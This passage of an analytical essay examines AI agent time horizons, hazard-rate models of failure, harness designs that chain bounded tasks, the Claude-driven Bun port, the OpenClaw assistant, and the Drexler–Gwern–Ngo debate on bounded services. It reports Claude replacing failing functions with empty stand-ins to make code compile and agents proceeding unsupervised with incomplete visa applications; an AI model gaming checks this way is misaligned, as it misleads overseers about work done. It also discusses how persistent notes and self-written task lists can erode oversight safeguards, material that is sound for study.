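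OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers harder work, the tasks that the company's own researchers give to agents. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those hours are human working time, not how long an agent ran before someone stepped in. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially as tasks become more complex. That is probably right, although a count of interventions does not distinguish between a researcher rescuing a failing run and one changing her mind.

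OpenAI also states that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure adds up the running time of many agents, so it doesn't show how long any one agent worked alone. Four agents that each run for two hours make one eight-hour agent-workday. Delegated work had grown, since agents' total running time was still below human labour before June. People continued to set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

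### How far length depends on the kind of work

Most of these figures come from programming, where a test can often show whether the work is right. Computer use leaves less room for error. In one of XLANG Lab's jobs, the agent has to file a reimbursement claim by following a written policy, operating an old web portal, matching receipts against bank charges and responding to an email that arrives partway through. The jobs average about 27 checkpoints, and a run counts as complete only if it passes all of them.

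In XLANG Lab's comparison of models on computer-use jobs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on jobs of 137 to 163 minutes, and every model scored zero on longer ones. METR had published no time horizon for either of those two models by May 2026, but it put the slightly older Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on its mostly software tasks. Success on the computer-use jobs was well below 50% even for those under 45 minutes.

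Newer models do better. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the following scores alongside XLANG Lab's best original run:

| Model | Jobs completed | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
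| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark, and Meta and Anthropic were testing their own models. The tasks and grading also changed between the June and August releases, so small differences in the table mean little. The improvement over the original run is probably real, but Steel.dev gives no breakdown by task length, so it is unclear whether the newer models still fail on the longest jobs.

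Among the short jobs, human time was a poor guide to difficulty for agents. Of the jobs people finish in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, by XLANG Lab's thresholds for average partial score. In one hotel-booking job, a pop-up window keeps moving across the screen. A person closes it without much thought, but an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use.

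Agents also lost track of instructions and missed messages that arrived while they were working. In a job that involved applying for a US visa document, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence. They worked without supervision for longer than they should have on that job.

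## How the chance of success falls as tasks get longer

On METR's curves, every agent has a finite 50% horizon, beyond which it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose some agent's chance of success instead levelled off at 60%, so that it did no worse on a ten-year task than on a one-year task. It would have no 50% horizon, because its success rate would never fall that low. That would be a real break in the scale of task length, separating agents with finite reach from those with unlimited reach. No bounded task would be too long for such an agent, but it would not have to be open-ended in Drexler's sense, since each of its tasks could still have a fixed result, a budget and a deadline.

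### What unlimited reach would require

Statisticians who study how long things last before they fail, such as machine parts or hospital patients, describe the risk with a hazard rate. For an agent, this is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Call it λ(t), where t is how far the agent has got, measured in human time, and let S(t) be the chance of getting that far without failing. Over a short further stretch dt, the agent loses a fraction λ(t)dt of that chance:

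dS/S = −λ(t) dt

Adding up these losses from the start of the task, where S is 1, gives

ln S(t) = −Λ(t), so S(t) = exp(−Λ(t))

Here Λ(t) is the cumulative hazard, the integral of λ from zero to t. The chance of success stays above some positive level at every task length only if the cumulative hazard stays below a fixed limit. If the cumulative hazard grows without limit, however slowly, S(t) falls towards zero and every horizon is finite.

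A constant hazard fails this condition because Λ(t) is then λt, which grows without limit. The chance of success is S(t) = 2^(−t/h), which halves with every additional h hours, so the 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom.

METR's logistic curve, which statisticians call log-logistic because it uses the logarithm of time, declines more gently but fails too. Since S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), its cumulative hazard is

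Λ(t) = ln(1 + (t/h)^b)

For tasks much longer than h, the hazard is about b/t, so it halves each time t doubles. But each doubling also contains twice as many hours as the one before, so it adds about the same amount, b × ln 2, to the cumulative hazard, which never stops rising.

For success to level off, the hazard has to fall faster than this. For example, if it started at 5% an hour and halved every eight hours, the cumulative hazard would never exceed 0.58, so the chance of success would never drop below 56%. The agent's 50% horizon would then be infinite, but its 80% horizon would be only about 5.6 hours.

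Some work already comes close to meeting the condition. An agent that has to replace every letter in a text with the next letter of the alphabet can make a mistake on any letter if it works through them one by one. If it writes a short program instead, nearly all the risk is in writing the program, and a longer text adds hardly any. METR leaves such repetitive work out of its tests, so the harder case is work in which later steps depend on what earlier steps found.

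The logistic curve cannot show whether agents meet the condition on such work, because for any positive b the formula approaches zero as tasks get longer, regardless of how agents would perform on untested tasks. On METR's tasks, a success rate that levelled off at 10% for tasks longer than a thousand hours could look the same as one that kept falling.

### The odds on a 160-hour task

The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal far beyond it. If Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, which is METR's lower bound, a task ten times as long would take about a working month. With a constant hazard, the agent would have to survive ten half-lives, so its chance of success would be 1/2^10, or about 0.1%.

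Calculating the steepness of the logistic curve, b, requires a second point. The 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, so (3.1/16)^b = 1/4 and b is about 0.85. The odds of failure on the 160-hour task are then 10^0.85, or roughly seven to one, so the chance of success is about 12%.

Another common choice is the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), in which s sets the time scale. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. A Weibull curve through the same two points has a k of about 0.69 and gives a 3% chance of success. Its cumulative hazard, (t/s)^k, also grows without limit for any positive k.

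| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 1,600 hours | practically zero | less than one in a million | 2% |

Because 16 hours is only a lower bound, these figures illustrate the curves and do not predict any model's performance. If the true horizon were 32 hours, even a constant hazard would give a 3% chance of success on the 160-hour task. Still, an agent that succeeds once in eight attempts could be useful to someone who can easily check the result, but one that succeeds once in a thousand probably would not be.

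### Whether the hazard falls during a task

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He reasoned that a long task may consist of many steps, and that failing any one of them can make the whole attempt fail. An hour's work would then have the same chance of success whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

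Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He inferred that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

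People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded on more than 20% of them. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed steps. He also noted that the human data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

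He changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Every model had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, while the k for people was about 0.37. So if people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

Hamilton's estimates of k barely changed as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower at every stage of a task, so their curves had not changed shape in the way that levelling off would require. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value, because the model's 50% horizon was high but its 80% horizon was ordinary. He was puzzled when k was not closer. He also warned that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and that the two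 gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20.

Ord's two accounts share a problem, which he had raised in a footnote to the first. METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and some tasks may be harder per hour than others. If half of all tasks had a half-life of four hours and the other half had a half-life of 64 hours, the hazard would be constant for each kind. But nearly all the successes on 32-hour tasks would come from the easier kind, so in a curve drawn through all the results, the hazard would appear to fall from about 9% an hour to about 1%.

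Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, if b is 1 or less, the same logistic horizon curve can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard, tasks whose hazards rise, or tasks whose hazards fall to a limited extent. Because the curves are identical, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. This applies to the 160-hour example, where b is about 0.85.

Zhao then looked for the missing information in repeated runs of the same task. An agent with chance p of completing a task has chance p² of completing it in both of two independent runs. If the hazard is constant, p² should also be its chance of completing a task twice as long in a single run. If the rate at which both runs succeed instead matches the single-run success rate on tasks more than twice as long, the hazard falls during a task. If the matching tasks are less than twice as long, the hazard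 rises. In the Weibull case, the matching tasks are 2^(1/k) times as long as the original.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side. When Zhao paired only runs from different batches, the five strongest models in METR's old task set, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had intervals entirely on the rising side. For GPT-5, the matching tasks were only about 1.2 times as long. Results on the newer task set were less stable. Nine of the ten strongest models were on the rising side in the main analysis, but none were when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

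The test depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Repeated runs of a task must be independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and the overall success curve must be logistic. The result can be read as a change during a task only if a one-hour task also resembles the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise, it could mean only that, across tasks, difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need.

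Zhao's paper is a new single-author preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and reports checking the proofs personally. The proof about horizon curves follows from classical results and seems fairly secure. The estimates for particular models need an independent check. For now, though, Ord's revised claim that hazards fall during a task has lost its main support.

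In Zhao's model, the success rate levels off above zero as tasks get longer only if some share of tasks carries no hazard for the agent, and the level equals that share. This suggests that an agent would have an unlimited 50% horizon if at least half the tasks of every length carried no hazard for it.

### Lengthening one task at a time

Experiments that make the same task longer avoid the problem of comparing different tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The researchers also supplied the order of the words, so the models needed no outside knowledge and no plan.

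If a model gets each step right with a constant chance p and cannot correct itself, the number of steps it can complete at success rate s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. It is 693 steps at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Small gains in accuracy near 100% therefore lengthen the horizon greatly, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. The horizon is infinite only if accuracy per step is exactly 100%.

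In the experiment, accuracy per step was not constant. Most models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but mistakes in the history still lowered their accuracy, perhaps because a language model learns to continue whatever pattern it sees.

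Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this weakness. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they seldom referred back to those answers. A separate test measured how many steps a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written-out reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out more than six.

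Thinking did not make the hazard constant in another set of experiments. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Grok 4 and other models to shift letters, add long numbers or multiply strings of quantum operators without tools. A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 curves they measured. Success was near perfect on short sequences, then collapsed at a length between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task. These models wrote each answer in a single reply, whereas the thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' test started their reasoning afresh each turn, which could explain part of the difference.

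*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that the hazard can differ between parts of the same job. A small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. Its hazard of misjudging whether a record had appeared before rose from 0.2% to 1.1% per step after the halfway point, but it never miscounted the records. Part of the rise came from the test's design, because records that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps could occur only late. But the model also mistook new records for old ones 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first.

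Serval then added 10 to the model's count partway through the task. In all 20 trials the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 trials. The model could use a correction but did not correct the count on its own. An error of this kind would have made the rest of the ledger wrong.

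In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), Mittal tested nine older models on tasks of up to 32 steps. One task required an agent to follow a chain in which each link became visible only after the agent had inspected the previous one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of four links, 87% of the time on chains of eight, and 13% of the time on chains of 16. If the chance of failure at each link were constant, the 87% rate at eight links would imply about 76% at 16. Mittal nevertheless reports that constant reliability per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The paper's projections to longer jobs are not usable, because its formula gives a 2% chance of success on an eight-step task for which the paper reports 42%.

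Most of these experiments suggest that the hazard rises as a task goes on, whereas unlimited reach requires it to fall. They may exaggerate the problem for agents that do real work. An agent debugging software can rerun the tests and learn that something is wrong, while a model adding numbers without tools usually gets no such signal. A program could also do most of these artificial tasks perfectly.

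Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. As tasks got longer, the average score, which included credit for completed parts, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Because the score includes partial credit, the small drop in document processing doesn't establish that the chance of finishing the whole job held steady. The study also compared different tasks at each length, so its results have the same ambiguity as METR's. Testing agents repeatedly on the same realistic task at several lengths would help to resolve it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) comes closer to this by using families of tasks that require more and more steps.

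### Error recovery and growth to infinity

The curves so far each describe a single agent. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that horizons could grow faster than exponentially from one generation of agents to the next and become unlimited at a finite date. This could happen through error recovery, because an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes fails only from the ones it doesn't repair.

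Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake every two hours of human time, on average, and repairs 90% of them. Its hazard is then 5% an hour and its 50% horizon is about 14 hours. If it repaired 95%, the horizon would be 28 hours. At 99% it would be 139 hours, at 99.9% nearly 1,400, and at 100% there would be no limit.

How the horizon grows depends on how quickly the share of unrepaired mistakes shrinks. If that share halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals, growing exponentially but staying finite. If the recovery rate instead rose by one percentage point every month, it would go from 90% to 100% in ten months, and the horizon would then be unlimited. Something like this might happen if recovery is a general skill, so that an agent able to notice a mistake after a week's work could also notice one after a year's. But some mistakes leave no visible sign, like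 the altered count in Serval's ledger, and a few of those would be enough to keep the horizon finite.

METR has a simpler argument for faster growth in the long run. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would by definition have an infinite horizon at that rate. If anyone builds such a system, the trend must become faster than exponential before then. The argument doesn't establish whether or when that will happen.

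Using data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth of time horizons better than one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The faster growth since 2024 is consistent with the AI Futures Project's argument, but also with a single change of pace around that time. A continuing acceleration should have shortened the doubling time further. Faisal's second-hand figure of about 3.6 months is no shorter than METR's 89 days, although it may not come from comparable tasks.

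Nguyen and Fithian, using data up to May 2026, still describe the growth as exponential. They cite a February 2026 reanalysis by Jonas Moss, which concluded that METR's data are not enough to distinguish between trajectories.

A simple calculation shows why it is so hard to tell a constant doubling time from a shrinking one. If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours after a year. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon is about 167 hours after a year and becomes infinite after 40 months. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is proportionally far wider than the gap between 128 and 167 hours. After two years the horizons would be about 1,000 and 6,600 hours. That gap is large enough to detect, but only with tasks far longer than any METR now has.

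## How bounded tasks are chained into work with no set end

An agent's time horizon limits what it is likely to finish in one attempt, but people can keep agents working for much longer by chaining attempts. They divide the job, save the result of each part, and start each run where the last one stopped. The harness does most of this through a few mechanisms that relax different limits.

### How a harness extends a run

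The basic loop of commands and results already relaxes the limit on time, because the model can take as many steps as the harness allows. The tools also widen the agent's scope, since it can change whatever they give it access to.

Every command and result adds text, and the loop soon fills the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to a window of 200,000, the window is full after 100 steps. The harness can then have the model summarise the text so far and replace it with the summary. A summary of 10,000 tokens leaves room for another 95 steps, and the harness can repeat this indefinitely, so the window no longer limits how long the work can continue. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that a model with a short context can therefore work through a very long task, at some risk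 to correctness. The agent may later need a detail that the summary left out.

Notes and files reduce that risk. The agent writes its plan, decisions and progress to disk and reads back what it needs. Xu and colleagues describe InfiAgent, a system that keeps plans, intermediate results and tool outputs in a directory so an interrupted task can resume from the record. This relaxes the time limit further, because a new run can continue unfinished work. It also weakens one of the safeguards Drexler lists, restarting a system from a saved checkpoint to control what information it retains, because a restart erases little if the agent's notes survive it.

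Sub-agents mainly relax the limit on resources. An agent hands parts of the job to other agents, each with its own context window, and they work in parallel, using more computing power at once. This helps only if the parts don't depend on one another, as with a thousand separate one-hour problems, which METR does not count as a thousand-hour task. METR treats a search for particular passages in ten million words of text the same way. A thousand sub-agents could do either job quickly even if none of them could manage a two-hour task.

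Retries spend more time and resources on the same result. If an agent has chance p of completing a piece of work, and a check catches every failure, the chance that all n pieces succeed within k independent attempts each is

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

If a job has 1,000 pieces and each attempt at a piece has a 50% chance of success, finishing the whole job is practically impossible with one attempt per piece. The chance rises to 38% with up to ten attempts per piece and 99.9% with up to twenty. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are less so, since METR's agents often fail the same task every time. A retry can also repeat an action that already took effect, such as a payment. Xu and colleagues therefore want the harness to record whether an action was only attempted, whether the other software accepted it, whether it changed anything, and whether a check confirmed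 the change.

A schedule removes the remaining time limit by restarting the agent every hour or whenever a certain event happens, so the work no longer ends when a run does. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent that keeps a service within its operating limits needs only a short run each week but stays responsible for the whole quarter.

### When the task list never runs out

Suppose each task runs for at most ten minutes and costs at most a dollar. N tasks then cost at most N dollars, but the per-task limits don't cap N. Every task can therefore meet Drexler's definition of a bounded service while the process as a whole does not.

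Many harnesses take tasks from a list until the list is empty. The list can also grow, because repairing one fault may reveal others. If each finished task adds r new ones on average, a list that starts with n tasks leads to an expected total of

n + nr + nr² + … = n/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. A list of 1,000 tasks grows to 2,000 when r is 0.5 and to 10,000 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the expected total is infinite. A gradual change in r can therefore turn a job that ends into one with no expected end, although no single task has become any longer. Tasks can also arrive from outside, as email does, and then the list keeps refilling even if r is zero.

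An overall stopping rule can keep a chain of bounded tasks from running indefinitely. A date always works if the harness enforces it. A rule such as "stop when every test passes" works only if the agents can reach that point, so it needs a deadline or a budget as a backup. The budget has to cover the whole chain. A total of $100 ends the work when the money runs out, whereas $100 a month only limits the rate of spending.

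A loop can run endlessly whether or not anything carries over from one run to the next. Without memory, a million runs are like a million separate translations, but when later runs build on earlier ones, the chain can pursue a project that no single run could finish.

It also matters who writes the next task. A person who writes each task can redirect the work or stop it. A program such as a compiler can generate tasks, but only of a fixed kind. If the agent writes them, limiting the scope of each task no longer limits the scope of the series, because each task can lead a little further from the original assignment.

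### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs and builds software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so this is a company's account of its own product. Part of this account has some outside support. Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which is consistent with Sumner's statement that Anthropic already ships the Rust version in Claude Code.

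Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude saved the conclusions as a guide. Other agents compiled a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. The agents used these two files as shared memory for all the work that followed. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. One Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. He ran about 50 workflows like this, with up to 64 Claudes working at once.

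By METR's rule, much of the translation was parallel volume, because agents could work on hundreds of files at the same time. When it came to making the files work together, more of the steps depended on earlier ones, because the program had to compile before it could start and start before anyone could test it. When the agents untangled circular dependencies in the code, they uncovered about 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness grouped and used as the next task list. Later, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

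Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. This doesn't mean the model has a 6,000-hour time horizon, because much of the work could be split up, and Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Retrying with the same instructions might well have produced more stand-ins.

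The three limits held to very different degrees. The limit on the result was firm. Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks, had to pass on six platforms without anyone skipping or deleting a test, and then Sumner had to decide to merge the code. The limit on time was looser, since he had planned to spend a week on a trial. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he mentions no spending limit set in advance. He used the operating system to restrict the tests' memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The port was a very large job with a definite end, determined mostly by the tests and Sumner's decision to merge.

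It also led to work with no set end. A program now feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers around the clock and sends any bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for people to review. Claude had proposed about 15 fixes this way when Sumner wrote. Each fix is a small, bounded task, but the search for bugs will continue until someone stops it.

### An assistant with no end date

OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through ordinary messaging apps. According to *OpenClaw*, an independent overview, the assistant launched in late January 2026 and stores its conversations, memory and skills as plain files. Users can give it an ongoing task, such as watching an inbox and a calendar.

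OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how the agent keeps working between messages. By default, the harness wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some types of login. The agent's instructions are to read a checklist, follow it strictly, avoid reviving tasks from old conversations, and reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. A typical checklist has the agent look for urgent email every half hour and for meetings that need preparation every two hours.

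By default, each run lasts at most ten minutes. At 48 runs a day, or about 17,500 a year, that allows up to eight hours of running time a day. Users can confine the runs to certain hours, but otherwise they continue day and night. The defaults also set no end date, so the total running time has no limit. The user stops the runs by setting the interval to zero.

Memory can carry over between runs through the agent's conversation or its checklist. Runs normally take place in the agent's main conversation, so the agent can see what happened earlier. Users can instead choose a fresh session for each run, which OpenClaw recommends mainly because it costs much less. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar choice for Nous Research's Hermes agent, in which a heartbeat continues the current conversation and a scheduled job starts a new one each time. Even in a fresh session, OpenClaw's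 agent reads the checklist, and the user can authorise it to rewrite the checklist when it goes out of date. One run can then set the tasks of the next without sharing a conversation with it.

The user's settings determine how wide the mandate is. ClawDocs, an unofficial guide, shows a weekly summary job that can only read files and search the assistant's memory, and a daily reminder that has no tools. Either could repeat for years without the agent gaining new powers. By contrast, a set of instructions that a user published on ClawHub lists work the assistant may do without asking, including reorganising its memory files, updating documentation and publishing its own changes to code.

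If the checklist file is empty, OpenClaw skips the run to save money, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Deleting the checklist therefore gives the agent more discretion than emptying it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a revised system in which every recurring check is a separate job with its own schedule, instructions and history. That should make it easier to see what the agent is doing and to restrict one job without changing the others.

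An assistant like this has no set end, but it can have quite narrow limits on its scope and resources. It is much less open-ended than Drexler's money-maximiser, even though it may run longer than the port of Bun did.

### Why tools might become agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that limits on what an AI may do are unstable in a competitive market. A tool AI gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as a map app does when it suggests a route. An agent AI carries out the action itself. Gwern expects people to prefer agents because they want the result, which here is arriving without having to drive.

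Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If people's steps take up a share h of the total time and AI does everything else s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the AI becomes, this factor never exceeds 1/h. A person who accounts for half the time limits the process to twice its original speed. So as AI improves, the person causes a growing share of the remaining delay, and there is more to gain from removing that person. Gwern's example is a form of chess played with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the human players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

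Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which outside software to use should learn and reason better than one that can't. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by taking no other action, so in principle it should never do worse. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that current companies build agents because their users want them.

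The Bun port supports Gwern's point about delay. The finished change added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would have needed about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read it. Sumner read a good deal of the code but relied on AI reviewers and the tests for the rest. Taking a person out of each small decision made it possible to finish in 11 days. The agents still had only one assignment, however, and it came to an end. Gwern contrasts advising with acting, whereas Drexler contrasts limited with unlimited goals, so a system can be fully an agent in Gwern's sense and still be bounded in Drexler's.

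### Whether the parts become one agent

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services need not behave as a single agent, even if each service is itself a rational agent. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one. Some services can compete with others or criticise their work, and a client can consult one without consulting the rest. He grants that developers could combine services to build a single agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour could also emerge without anyone intending it.

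The Bun workflows used this kind of separation. The reviewing Claudes saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught a fault that would have made Bun free the same memory twice. But Drexler also says independent checks need diverse systems, and here the writers and reviewers were copies of one model. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, that got past both the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, the sort of mistake similar reviewers might easily share.

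The port stayed bounded because it had a fixed result to reach, not because the agents were separate. Dozens of them worked towards that result through shared files and a common task list, so for 11 days they could reasonably count as one goal-directed system.

OpenClaw is a harder case for Drexler because his argument is mostly about services that exist side by side and can check each other, whereas OpenClaw's runs follow one another. In the default setup, the runs share a conversation, a checklist and a mandate, so the chain looks more like one agent that keeps pausing. It looks more like a collection of services when the runs use fresh sessions and restricted tools to do jobs that a person has written. Drexler is right that combining services need not produce a single agent, but the outcome depends heavily on what passes from one run to the next.

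### What open-endedness adds

Drexler also replies that agents with open-ended goals offer no compelling value. He says people value AI for concrete services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that neither economic nor military competition requires a system that sets its own goals. The port fits this argument well, since Sumner wanted a working version of Bun, and an agent that went on to pursue its own aims would have added nothing he was paying for.

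The assistant fits less well, because part of its appeal is that it has no end date. The independent overview reports that about 373,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. Stars are more like bookmarks than purchases, but they suggest that many people want an assistant that acts without a new request each time, though not necessarily one with unlimited scope or resources. Each run also costs money for computing, which is a reason to limit the assistant's activity. OpenClaw skips runs when no task is due and offers cheaper sessions that carry less history.

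Drexler's claim is also about what people need, not what they will build. He thinks developers will probably create general agents "unless actively prevented", partly because so many people want to build them, and he accepts that advanced services would make this easier. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* similarly argues that anyone who can build safe AI systems can probably build dangerous agents with the same methods.

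Gwern's argument is strongest when applied to the task list, because writing the next task is also a human step and takes up a larger share of the time as agents get faster. A user who lets OpenClaw add one item to its own checklist saves a minute and takes little risk. If the user keeps doing this, more of each run's tasks come from earlier runs, and r rises towards 1. The assistant could gradually lose its limits on scope without anyone deciding to build an open-ended agent.

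## Whether agents keep to the limits they are given

An enforced limit, such as a timeout, a spending cap or a missing permission, acts from outside the agent, while an observed limit is one the agent keeps because someone told it to. By default, OpenClaw's harness ends a run after ten minutes, whether or not the model has finished. The instruction to follow the checklist strictly works only if the model obeys it.

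The same limit can often be set either by instruction or by restricting access. The clinic moving its patient records could tell its agent to stay out of the billing system, or it could withhold the password. Withholding the password is safer, but the clinic has to know beforehand that the agent won't need it. That gets harder as tasks get longer, since a 20-hour migration may involve systems nobody thought of at the start. The clinic will probably grant wide access and use instructions to limit what the agent does with it, so more depends on whether the agent follows them.

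A longer run also gives an agent more chances to break an instruction. In the terms that Wang and colleagues use, a run complies with policy only if every action in it was authorised. Suppose an agent stays within its instructions with chance q at each action, independently of the rest. Its chance of complying throughout n actions is

q^n

If an agent has a 99.99% chance of keeping to its limits at each action, it complies throughout 99% of runs of 100 actions, 90% of runs of 1,000 and 37% of runs of 10,000. A user would hardly ever see a lapse in short tasks, but lapses become normal in long ones even though the chance of one at each action stays the same.

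### Ngo's objection and Drexler's answer

Drexler's model relies on enforcement and on his expectation that a service will have nothing to gain outside its task. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubted that this expectation would hold for the most capable systems. Humans, the only known example of general intelligence, developed it by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way, and Ngo expected researchers to train agents similarly in simulated worlds. Even if people then used those agents as services, he wrote, "they wouldn't be bounded in the way predicted by CAIS". On this view, an agent's goals come from its training, and assigning it a narrow job does not change them.

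He accepted that training could make many services naturally bounded and short-sighted. An overseer that assigns work to other services was a harder case, he thought, because it would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case their disagreement would be about whether the divided version could compete.

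In his report, Drexler grants that open-ended experience may be essential for general intelligence, but he separates the skills an agent learns from the goals it pursues. He argues that an agent can use curiosity and imitation to learn an unlimited range of bounded tasks without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. He suspects that biology is why people expect the two to go together. If open-ended training did produce a dangerous agent, developers could transfer its skills to a more compact system that lacks its goals. But he concedes that skill at acting in the world brings "unique risks", such as political manipulation.

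Today's agents provide only an imperfect test of this dispute. They learned mostly from text and then from training on tasks, rather than from the free interaction that Ngo described, and their behaviour is only indirect evidence of their goals. But researchers can test whether a system with very general skills stays within a task when told the task's limits.

### Working for a set time

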